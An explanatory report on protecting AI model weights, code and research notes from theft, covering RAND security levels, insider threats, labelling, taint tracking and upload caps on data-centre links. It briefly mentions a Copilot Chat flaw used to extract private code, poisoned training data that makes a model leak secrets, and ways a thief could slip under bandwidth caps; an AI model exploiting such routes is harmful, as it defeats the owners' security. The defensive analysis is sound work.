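# Data Loss Prevention and Egress Controls for Model Weights and Source Code

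## What has to be kept in and how it can leave

Data loss prevention (DLP) is software that inspects data as it moves and logs, warns about or blocks transfers that break a company's policy. It is one type of egress control, meaning a control on data leaving a computer, network or building. AI developers use egress controls to protect their models' weights, the source code that trains and runs the models, and the documents in which researchers record what works.

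Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data. Many people who could take a file out are allowed to open it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, applies "unauthorised" to the transfer rather than the login, so an employee with legitimate access who passes material to an outsider is acting without authorisation. That employee is an insider, someone whose job gives them access to the company's systems. Most insiders work at an endpoint, which is a laptop, workstation or phone.

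### The three assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The leading American companies mostly don't disclose the size of their models, so open models give the best measure. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, stored at about four bits each according to Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* (2026). At half a byte per weight, that is 1.4 TB. The 96 files that the cloud provider Hyperstack downloaded came to 1.56 TB, because the format also needs scaling factors and keeps some parts at higher precision. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would fill 5.6 TB. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot put online in November 2026, has the same number of weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

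Weights belong on servers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the public service that customers query, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Few of the people who use a model in these settings need to read the weight file.

A thief who takes the whole file avoids the cost of training the model, which public estimates put at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. According to RAND, the thief still has to pay for the computing power to run the model and work out its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Half the file is worth far less than half as much, because a query passes through every layer of a model in turn (Kimi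 K3 has 93) and a copy with missing layers does not work until someone retrains it to fill the gap. Even a fragment, though, can reveal something about the design.

Source code is thousands of times smaller than model weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The release came to 512,000 lines and 59.8 MB of debugging files, according to NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*. A company's main repository, with its history of changes, can be much larger, and this report uses 1 GB as a round figure. Code is stored in that repository and on the laptop of every engineer who has made a working copy.

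Research documents are smaller still. A 50 KB note holds about 8,000 words of plain text. Such notes turn up in many places, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention shared document tools, email attachments, chat logs, notebooks on personal devices, abandoned code branches and drafts of conference talks. They call what a thief wants from these sources "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, whether in code, documents, messages or somebody's head.

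Stolen weights give a thief one model to use, while a stolen insight can help build several generations of models. The RAND team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Doing so would have required chips, data and engineers, but a thief without those can still sell the idea to someone who has them.

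Partial copies of source code also differ from partial copies of weights. A tuning trick fits into a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief who steals 1 percent of a repository may therefore get nothing of interest, or may get the one function that mattered.

### Size divided by rate

How long a theft over a network takes is a matter of simple division:

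time to remove = size ÷ rate

Suppose a thief can move 1 TB a day, or about 11.6 MB a second, a rate many home connections exceed. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a connection a hundred times slower.

| Asset | Size | Time at 1 TB a day | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 2 TB | 2 days | 200 days |
| Code repository | 1 GB | 86 seconds | 2.4 hours |
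| Research note | 50 KB | 4 milliseconds | 0.4 seconds |

A transfer of weights that takes two days gives a security team a chance to notice it and cut it off, and one that takes 200 days gives the team many chances. A defender can therefore do much to protect weights by measuring the volume of outgoing data and limiting its rate, without knowing what any packet contains. Output-bandwidth caps, which are hard limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, use this approach.

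Slowing the connection does nothing to protect the note. To make the note take two days to leave, a company would have to limit the connection to about one character every three and a half seconds, and nobody could work at that speed. The repository falls in between, since a slower connection adds hours, which help only if somebody is watching during that time. For code and documents, the controls have to determine what the data is, who is moving it and where it is going. These are harder to determine than the amount of data, and software makes mistakes that let some thefts through and interrupt honest work. The alternative is to let fewer people have a copy.

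Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this as the lack of a natural "size defense". They also see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind today's language models changed the field, but one researcher could explain its core to another over the phone.

### Four people the controls face

Careless employees leak data by accident. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that somebody bundled a debugging file into a routine Claude Code update and pushed it to the public registry from which developers download software. The file pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, and copies spread across the code-hosting site GitHub within hours. Anthropic called it human error and "not a security breach". Days earlier, according to Fortune (2026),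 the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model. Such accidents are common outside AI as well. According to a figure cited by RAND, organisations disclosed the data themselves by mistake in more than 11 percent of reported American data breaches. Careless people do not hide what they do, so a warning or an automatic check before release has a good chance of stopping them.

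A departing employee knows what is valuable, keeps legitimate access until the last day and may feel that the work is theirs to take. RAND cites a Chinese national at a major American technology firm who, according to a 2025 US indictment, uploaded proprietary technical information and left to start a company. Software can find traces of an upload like that, but not of what an employee remembers, and some former employees do not realise that what they know is a trade secret.

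Planted and recruited insiders work for somebody else. An intelligence service or a rival can recruit an employee with money, threats or an appeal to their convictions. Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for money, and Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst, spied out of political sympathy. A well-resourced service can also train its own candidate and help them win the job, which RAND treats as a separate attack route. This person has time to learn what sets off an alert and how to avoid triggering one.

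The last of the four is an intruder who uses a stolen password or a hijacked laptop and so appears in the logs under an employee's name. Passwords and keys are fairly easy to find. RAND cites a figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub contain an unprotected secret. RAND also notes that measures against insiders reduce the risk from intruders who pass for them. The two threats overlap only in part, because an intruder on another continent cannot pocket a drive or read a whiteboard, but also has no job to lose and may know how to switch off the monitoring software.

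### RAND's two frameworks

A control that stops the first of these people may do nothing against the third, so a security team has to specify whom it is defending against. RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers into five "operational capacities" and matches each with a security level (SL), the strength of defence that should hold against it. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and describes 38 ways of stealing weights.

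| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources and far better access |
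| 4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, and state powers such as intercepting communications |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND is less confident about defenses at the higher levels. It says a level 3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but only that a level 5 system "could plausibly" claim to thwart most of them. Insiders are first included at level 3, so a company that has done everything on the level 2 list has not yet planned for an employee who turns against it, though RAND counts insiders among the biggest risks at that stage. The level also depends on who is behind the insider. A disgruntled engineer acting alone belongs at level 3, while one placed by a foreign service has the same access but is backed by a level 4 or 5 operation.

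The 2024 report did not cover source code and architecture. The second report, which RAND published on 20 July 2026, covers them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep the five attacker capacities and define five matching insight security levels, each of which adds measures to those for weights. A company can choose different levels for the two, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

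The report's list of attack routes has 44 entries, 38 of which carry over from the earlier report on weights. The six new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee out in conversation, the knowledge of former employees, and poisoned training data that makes a model copy secrets somewhere less secure. Five of the six need no file to cross the company's network. The main difference from the earlier report is that insights can leak through brief conversations and screens that other people can see, which convey far too little information to leak weights. A microphone in a meeting room may be enough to steal a training method, but it is only one step in a long operation to steal weights.

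The evidence for this is expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by correspondence. They first filled in worksheets rating how feasible each route was for each class of attacker and how well defences would work, and the researchers then looked for gaps between the two sets of ratings. Eight specialists also gave 45-minute interviews. The specialists rated human routes as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, and workshop participants were most concerned about these routes. The ratings are opinions about what attackers could do, not counts of actual thefts. Only one of the twenty specialists had expertise in AI research, while three had expertise in spying through people, so the panel may have known more about the listeners in these conversations than about the researchers talking to them. Still, the central claim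 hardly depends on the panel, because a researcher can give away a method in a few sentences if that is all it takes to describe it.

### The ways out

The servers' network connection is the obvious exit for weights because it is fast and the weights are already on the servers. Laptops have their own connections, which carry email, chat and web traffic all day, so a 50 KB note sent from one is easy to miss.

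The calculation above doesn't apply to removable media. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, and once someone has filled it, the transfer rate no longer matters. Much of the defense for weights is to keep them off any machine where an employee can plug in a drive. RAND calls for this from level 2, which allows weights only on servers. This doesn't work for code and documents, which are already on employees' laptops.

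Personal cloud accounts are hard to control because an employee's private storage or AI assistant may run on the same service the company pays for, and the two can look alike to a filter that checks only web addresses. Code can also leave through repositories, which engineers routinely copy to do their work, or through the release process, as happened with Claude Code. AI assistants add another route. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, researchers showed in 2025 that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat let attackers extract source code and keys from private repositories.

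The remaining routes out are screens and people. Anyone who can see a screen can photograph it, even from outside the room. The RAND team cites American drug agents who in 1980 used a telescope to read the labels on containers in a flat across the street. People also share what they know at conferences, at dinners and in their next job. DLP has no data to inspect when that happens. RAND's researchers instead propose training, confidentiality agreements, exit interviews, and a rule that each team knows only what it needs.

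## Deciding where weights, code and documents may be kept

Every machine that holds a copy of an asset adds ways for it to get out, so a security team starts by reducing the number of such machines. RAND's level 2 allows weights only on servers, never on laptops, and forbids copying them so that they become what RAND calls "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". The company encrypts the weights and holds the keys in a separate key-management system. Under the looser level 1, most copies sit in a cloud provider's data centre, but some may be elsewhere.

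The level 2 rule removes the routes that start from a laptop, such as a USB drive, an email attachment, a browser upload, a sync program or theft of the laptop itself. An intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop finds no weights on it and has to use the engineer's access to reach a server. The remaining routes are the servers' network connections, the disks in the data centre and the people who administer the servers.

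All this depends on the rule covering every copy. Researchers make extra copies for experiments, and people forget about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that less secure copies of sensitive data contributed to breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport. Level 2 therefore requires either a mechanism to prevent stray copies of weights or regular network searches to find them. Such searches are practical because a terabyte file is easy to spot.

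Level 3 also limits what people can do with the copies on the servers. Staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and most jobs need no more access than that. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have any access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls sharply, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Restricted interfaces ease this conflict because they let people use a model without being able to take it.

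### Why code and documents are harder to confine

Engineers must read code to edit it, so an interface that hides the contents is no use. More people also need access. In RAND's example, researchers need a model's architecture to improve the model, and engineers need it to make the model run efficiently. One idea can also exist in several forms. A training recipe may be in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads, and restricting access to the document doesn't protect the other two. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match particular controls to particular types of insight. They consider complete isolation extremely difficult and possibly infeasible.

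A company can still reduce the number of copies. At level 3, its build systems assemble the sensitive parts of a program only when a job needs them, then delete or lock the result. At level 4, exported copies expire on a set date or when a project ends.

### Inventory, labels and compartments

The first step is to list the company's weights, code and documents, where each copy is kept and who needs it. The list should include backups, old branches and chat exports as well as the official repository. It also helps to record how long each insight will stay valuable, because one that rivals will find within weeks needs less protection than one that will give an advantage for years.

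The company then gives each item a sensitivity label, such as "internal", "restricted" or "highly restricted", based on how much damage its disclosure would do. The label determines where people may store the item, who approves access and what the company logs.

A compartment is a group of files and systems that only certain people may use. At level 3, each compartment has a codeword and a list of named people and their permissions. The company's login system enforces the list, so a person removed from it loses access to every connected system.

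Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how the recipe depends on the mix of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, Chen's manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary because Chen doesn't need the rest. At level 3, the owner of the training compartment must authorise the transfer, a member of the compartment writes the summary, and monitoring software raises an alert because the two groups have never exchanged material before.

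An intruder who takes over Chen's account at level 3 gets only the summary. However, what used to take a chat message now requires an approval process.

### File-system tags and taint tracking

A label inside a document works only if an application reads it and acts on it. A file-system tag is harder to ignore because the operating system stores it with the file and checks it whenever a program tries to use the file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest building such tags with SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. SELinux rules can limit which programs open a tagged file, block writes to unapproved folders and prevent syncing to outside cloud storage.

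An ordinary tag belongs to a file rather than to the information in it. If a program copies text from a tagged file into a new one, the new file's tag may depend on the folder it is saved in. Harvan and Pretschner point out in *State-based Usage Control Enforcement with Data Flow Tracking using System Call Interposition* that a restriction on spreading data likely has to cover all copies of a file. They enforce such restrictions at the level of system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to read, write or send data.

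In taint tracking, the kernel (the core of the operating system) marks a program as tainted when it opens a protected file. Any file that the program then writes inherits the mark, as does any other program that receives data from it. The kernel blocks transfers of tainted data to unapproved destinations, such as removable drives, unless somebody has granted a logged exemption.

The kernel can track which files a program reads and writes, but usually not which text came from which file. If an engineer has a training recipe and a lunch menu open in the same editor, both may end up marked as sensitive. Over time the mark spreads to harmless files, and staff ask for more exemptions. A file also loses its mark when it is sent to a machine that doesn't support tracking.

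### An example: one recipe, four steps

Suppose an engineer on the training team has the recipe in a word-processor document labelled "highly restricted" on a company laptop. She opens it, copies it, exports the text and puts the export in a folder that syncs to a personal cloud account. The tag rules let the editor write to ordinary folders because she also uses it for everyday documents.

| Step | Label and DLP | Access list | File-system tag | Taint tracking |
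|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file | DLP can log the access | Admits her by name | Lets an approved editor read the file | Marks the editor |
| Copies it within the same folder | The copy keeps the label | Covers the copy | The copy takes the folder's tag | Marks the copy |
| Exports plain text to an ordinary folder | The text file has no field for a label | Does not cover the export | The export has no tag | Marks the export |
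| Puts the export in the sync folder | DLP has to recognise the text itself | No effect | No tag to enforce | Blocks the transfer and logs it |

If she had put the original in the sync folder, DLP could have blocked it based on its label, and the operating system could have blocked it based on its tag. Labels and tags therefore work better against accidents, in which people usually move the original, than against someone who deliberately converts a file first. The company could make the tags stricter by blocking the editor from writing outside tagged folders, but then she would need a second editor for her everyday work.

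### Remote workspaces

A remote workspace extends the server-only rule to code. The files, editor and compiler run on a company server. The laptop sends keystrokes and mouse movements and gets back only a picture of the screen, so it holds no code for a thief to take or a sync program to upload. The company also has to restrict file transfers and clipboard sharing between the server and the laptop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include remote-access systems in their level 3 clipboard and screen-capture rules.

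A screen shows roughly 50 lines of 80 characters, or 4 KB of code. The 1 GB repository would fill 250,000 screens. Paging through them at one per second would take almost three days, while copying the repository as a file at 1 TB a day would take 86 seconds. The 50 KB research note fills only 13 screens. A remote workspace therefore makes it much harder to take a whole repository but does little to protect a single idea.

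The engineer, or an intruder using her account, can still run commands on the server and send code out through its network connection. But the company controls the server completely and can filter its traffic more strictly than a laptop's. Some development tools resemble remote workspaces but run the editor on the laptop and fetch the text of each file from the server. They respond faster, but they put code back on the laptop.

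Engineers working on a remote desktop notice the delay first. Light in optical fibre takes about 40 milliseconds to reach a server 4,000 km away and return, and compressing and displaying the picture adds more. This delays every keystroke, so the servers need to be near the staff. Nobody can work on a plane, and a failed connection or server stops everyone who depends on it. Debugging a training job may get easier because the workspace can sit beside the chips and data that the job uses, but faults involving a device on the engineer's desk are harder to debug. Crash files have to stay on the server because they can contain pieces of code.

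RAND's security levels also restrict how and where engineers may work remotely. Level 3 bars personal devices from insight work, even through a remote desktop. Level 4 allows remote access only from approved, fixed office locations, which rules out hotels and shared offices, and level 5 forbids remote work on insights.

### Where RAND places each measure, and the dispute over productivity

| Level | Weights | Code and documents |
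|---|---|---|
| 2 | Servers only, with controls on copies | Managers share on a need-to-know basis; devices encrypt their disks |
| 3 | Interfaces that resist copying | Labels, compartments with named lists, file-system tags, DLP |
| 4 | Isolated storage | Taint tracking; separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | A completely isolated network, except for production use | Separate buildings and staff for the most sensitive compartments |

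One detail is inconsistent. The overview of level 2 for insights also includes access lists, whereas the detailed benchmarks introduce them at level 3.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, levels 1 and 2 disrupt daily work very little, level 3 constrains it noticeably, and levels 4 and 5 are likely to change how the whole organisation operates. The experts disagreed strongly about measures that would do serious harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it had serious drawbacks, but they differed over whether the benefits justified those drawbacks in a particular organisation.

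These are judgements rather than measurements of lost working time. The answer probably also differs within a company. A few people working on one valuable training method can tolerate slow approvals more easily than hundreds of engineers who share a codebase. That is an argument for small, strict compartments around the most valuable work and looser rules elsewhere.

### How labelling fails

Unlabelled derivatives are the most obvious gap, because people constantly turn documents into chat messages, slides and notes. Software makers have begun to make derivatives inherit labels automatically. Since 1 July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates have taken the highest sensitivity label among their sources, according to Kusenberg's *Copilot Created the Document* (2026). Coverage is still uneven. Windows Forum's *Copilot Audio Overview Inherits Strictest Purview Label When Saved to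 OneDrive* (2026) reports that audio summaries in a notebook have no label until a user saves them to Microsoft's cloud storage. Microsoft also plans a control that would keep unlabelled sensitive files out of its Cowork assistant's answers, with release estimated for January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

Over-labelling gets worse when documents inherit the labels of their sources. Kusenberg describes this as classifying by provenance rather than judging the content afresh, so a harmless summary of a secret report becomes as restricted as the report. Cautious authors also choose the highest label when in doubt. Once most files carry that label, it no longer helps anyone pick out the few that matter, and staff come to treat exemptions as routine.

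Access lists go out of date when people change teams and keep their old permissions. John reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (2026) that many employees can see far more than anyone intended, through public links, sites shared with the whole company and groups whose membership nobody has reviewed in years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for regular checks that each list matches the access people have.

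AI assistants turn these old mistakes into leaks. Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view, but it can find in seconds a file that a curious employee might never have come across. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, which sells software for policing AI agents, told John that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. Two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data, according to a CoreView survey of security leaders reported in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026).

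Labelling a file "Highly Confidential" doesn't by itself stop an AI assistant from processing it. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check which usage rights the label grants and whether a DLP rule applies to Copilot. Even a correct rule can fail, as it did in early 2026, when a coding error let Copilot Chat process confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite a rule against it. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February. The emails were in the users' own folders, so the fault was less serious than showing them to a colleague, but the rule had failed for at least two weeks.

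A coding assistant that searches the codebase can respect the permissions of the person asking, but one trained on code from every compartment may suggest a restricted method to anyone, because access lists don't cover what a model has learned. From level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to review any use of insight documents as training data and to keep the resulting models inside the same security boundary as the documents. To enforce its compartments, a company may therefore need a separate coding model for each of the most sensitive ones.

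## Capping the data that can leave systems holding weights

Once a company keeps its weights only on servers, a thief who can't enter the building has to take them out through the servers' network connection, where an output-bandwidth cap applies. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing what language models write, explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

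A cap on outbound data keeps working even when an intruder controls every server behind it, as long as the intruder doesn't also control the cap. Most other controls stop working once an attacker gets past them. A file permission, for example, does nothing against someone with administrator rights. Companies can tolerate a cap because customers need only a model's answers, which are tiny compared with its weights. A 1,000-word answer takes about 6 KB, so a 2 TB model is as large as about 330 million such answers.

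### The 2024 proposal and how its numbers held up

The idea of capping uploads was already familiar when Ryan Greenblatt worked out the details in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). In its most ambitious form, the company sets the cap so low that the total data the servers send out during the model's working life is smaller than the weights. Nobody could then steal the whole model over the network, even if the company never noticed the attempt.

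Greenblatt thought this might be possible because a company's best model would probably send out, at most, a few orders of magnitude more data than its own size. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb from 2022, developers train a model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each weight. If customers then drew vastly more tokens than that from the model, the developer would have done better to spend more on training. Cheaper models built for heavy use write far more text per weight, so the method suits them less.

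Greenblatt illustrated the scale with a hypothetical 100 TB GPT-6 that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people. At two bytes per token, the books total 1,600 TB, or 16 times the model's size, and only very strong compression would make them smaller than the model. Greenblatt, who spent about four hours on the post and disclaimed expertise in security, gave the scheme a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to physically attack the building and a 60 percent chance of being at least a useful line of defence.

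Since then the amount of text has grown roughly as Greenblatt assumed, while models seem to have grown much less. The post assumed GPT-6 would write about 1.1 trillion tokens a day. In October 2025 OpenAI's API was already handling about 8.6 trillion tokens a day, not counting ChatGPT. Models read most of those tokens. If they write a tenth, which is a guess, the output is 0.86 trillion tokens, or 1.7 TB, a day. Leading models appear to be far smaller than 100 TB. Anthropic calls its weights "multi-terabyte", and Kimi K3 fills 1.56 TB.

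Other estimates from early 2026 are just as rough, since only the companies know the real figures. One puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day and the size of a leading model at about 1 TB. Another puts output at 1 to 10 TB per data centre per day, for models of 1 to 10 TB. It is based on the roughly one quadrillion tokens Google processed in July 2025, again assuming that a tenth is output, and allows for growth since then.

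On any of these estimates, a popular model takes only days to send out as much data in text as its weights contain. The ambitious cap therefore fails for a busy public service unless the company compresses the text heavily. A less ambitious cap can still slow a theft until somebody notices it.

### Anthropic's caps

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was using caps of this kind, just after it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the caps "preliminary". It describes the main measures from more than 100 new security controls. Of these measures, Anthropic considered only the caps experimental, and the rest mostly followed the practice of other security-conscious companies.

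Anthropic reported an immediate benefit from setting the caps, because its staff first had to find out what data was leaving and why, which helped them detect and respond to intrusions. It said that security systems could also block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use pointed to a theft. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't that low yet. It also saw the caps as preparation for possibly having to move weights to an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the outside.

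In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put egress controls first in a list of ten notable measures and dropped the word "preliminary". It still claimed only that the caps make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". In a rented cloud, someone may be able to copy a file from one customer's storage to another's without sending it over the capped connection, so another measure on the list blocks Anthropic's systems from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter.

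The company's next risk report came out in August. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), egress limits are still among the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company plans "moonshot R&D for security" projects to defend against the best-resourced attackers.

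None of these accounts gives the limit in bytes or the number of days a theft would take, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the caps provide. Anthropic says its level 3 safeguards aren't meant to stop state attackers who target the company specifically, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Some of these insiders may also be able to change a cap or approve an exception to it.

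### Setting the limit

A security team starts by measuring what leaves now. Besides customers' answers, that includes logs, backups, engineers' remote sessions and copies for other sites. The team moves or stops whatever doesn't need to leave, then adds headroom, which is spare capacity for busy periods. The time a theft would take is again size divided by rate, and the rate depends on how much of the link the thief uses:

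time using only the headroom = model size ÷ (cap − legitimate output)

time using the whole link = model size ÷ cap

Take a 2 TB model that sends out 1 TB of legitimate data a day, with a cap of 1.5 TB a day.

| What the thief uses | Rate | Time to take 2 TB | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the headroom | 0.25 TB a day | 8 days | Traffic 25 percent above normal |
| All the headroom | 0.5 TB a day | 4 days | Traffic at the cap all day |
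| The headroom and a tenth of legitimate traffic | 0.6 TB a day | 3 days 8 hours | Missing or late answers |
| The whole link | 1.5 TB a day | 32 hours | The service goes down |

A thief who uses the whole link finishes soonest but causes an outage that engineers would investigate within minutes. One who stays within the headroom disturbs no customers, and the company has four days to notice the extra traffic, find its source and cut it off. But if the theft starts on a Friday evening and nobody looks at the alert until Monday morning, more than half the model will already be gone.

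A smarter thief could hide stolen data in answers that look ordinary. Greenblatt doubts that anyone could use much of the legitimate traffic this way for long, because customers would notice odd or poor answers. Companies can also check that outgoing answers came from the model, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends caps alongside such checks. The times in the table also assume that the thief doesn't compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), which studies how far a thief could shrink them, still ranks strict upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences.

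The easiest way to gain time is to cut the headroom. If customers receive 1 TB a day and the cap is 1.1 TB, a thief confined to the headroom would need 20 days to take the weights. But customers don't spread their questions evenly over the day. An output of 1 TB a day averages 11.6 MB a second, and if demand doubles at the busiest hour, the link has to carry 23 MB a second or customers wait. A link that always allows 23 MB a second can carry 2 TB a day, which leaves the thief 1 TB a day and cuts the four days to two. It is better to set a per-second limit that suits the busiest hour and a separate daily limit below what that rate would allow.

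The daily total should always cover the previous 24 hours. If the counter instead resets at midnight and nothing limits the rate, someone in the example could send the remaining 0.5 TB of the day's allowance just before midnight and the new 1.5 TB just after. Together these equal the whole model, which a 100 Gb/s connection could carry in under three minutes.

A company that runs the same model at several sites also has to add up the headroom of all of them, because a thief with access to ten sites can take a different tenth of the file from each. If every site has 0.5 TB of headroom a day, the thief can copy the full 2 TB in under ten hours. This makes Anthropic's point about new computing providers more pressing, since each new site adds another copy of the weights and another route for stealing them.

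### Choosing where to enforce it

A cap protects against a full compromise of the servers only if something other than the servers enforces it.

| Place | What the company assumes an attacker doesn't control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | The operating system and every administrator account | Whoever takes over the server can remove the cap |
| A network device, such as a firewall or switch | The device's own software and its administrator accounts | Traffic may have another way out; administrators can change the setting remotely |
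| The physical link | The building, the cables and the people who work on them | Raising the limit means changing equipment |

Software on the server is still worth having, because it is easy to adjust and catches accidents and unskilled thieves. A network device can keep enforcing the cap after an intruder takes over the servers, but only if every route out passes through it and its administrators use different accounts from the people who run the servers. If the accounts are shared, an intruder who steals one set of passwords can raise the cap and take the weights.

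A physical link's maximum speed limits how much data can leave, even if an attacker controls all the software in the building. But links come in a few standard speeds, and the cap of 1.5 TB a day works out to 139 Mb/s, which falls between two of them. A 100 Mb/s port carries at most 1.08 TB a day, which leaves almost no spare capacity for busy hours, while a 1 Gb/s port could carry the 2 TB model out in four and a half hours. The company would have to combine two slow links or buy hardware with a limit built in.

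Greenblatt suggests a data centre with a single exit for cables. Optical splitters would send a copy of the outgoing light to several independent counters, ideally from different manufacturers, so that one faulty or sabotaged counter wouldn't hide a theft. The counters need no internet connection and can show the total on a screen for staff to read. If the data centre receives far more data than it sends, some cables could be physically unable to carry data out.

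Counting bytes is much simpler than judging whether a message is suspicious. One reader made this point in the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* and added that a simple system supports stronger claims about its security. In the same year, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) listed hardware limits on data-centre connections as a way to protect weights.

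Even a perfect counter misses information that an attacker encodes in the timing of messages or in other side effects of computing. A small leak of this kind is tolerable for weights. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, calculates that a fairly small model of 70 billion weights would take more than three years to leave at 5 kilobits a second, while a 50 KB research note would take 80 seconds.

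### The SL5 standard and one-way links

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), requires a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those for training and running models. Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave each enclave, so that stealing the weights is infeasible "within acceptable time scales".

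Under the draft, each company sets its own limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The company must also watch for unusual traffic and test whether data can get out, but the hardware limit should hold even if the monitoring fails.

The rule works only if models are, in the draft's words, "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". The estimates of daily output suggest that many busy public services would not meet this condition and would need other controls. However, Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a company that uses AI to automate its own research. Such a company gets much of the value from its models without sending their full output outside the company. It can run systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, strip out the model's intermediate reasoning, and release a result or an experiment plan instead of a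 full transcript.

Data that exceeds the cap has to be moved between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Each enclave occupies a single site, and no network link may join two enclaves directly.

The draft acknowledges help from OpenAI's chief information security officer, a former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind and several Anthropic employees. It notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. Their help is not evidence that OpenAI or Google caps its own traffic.

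RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built centres for running finished models, secure against the most capable states. The design relies on data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction, typically because they have a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. An inward-pointing diode can deliver users' questions without giving an intruder a way to send weights out. The answers still need an outgoing link, and a diode there doesn't limit how much data leaves, so the company must also cap the amount.

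According to RAND, companies could build such centres now with proven technology. But limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them poorly suited to most services, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### What a cap costs engineers

The cap delays engineers copying their own 2 TB model to a second site as much as it delays a thief. Training checkpoints, which a run saves regularly so that it can resume after a fault, take even longer to move. With common training methods, a full checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per weight, or 34 TB for a model with 2.8 trillion weights, like Kimi K3. At 1.5 TB a day, copying it out would take more than three weeks. Checkpoints therefore have to stay in the data centre where the model is trained or be moved on physical drives.

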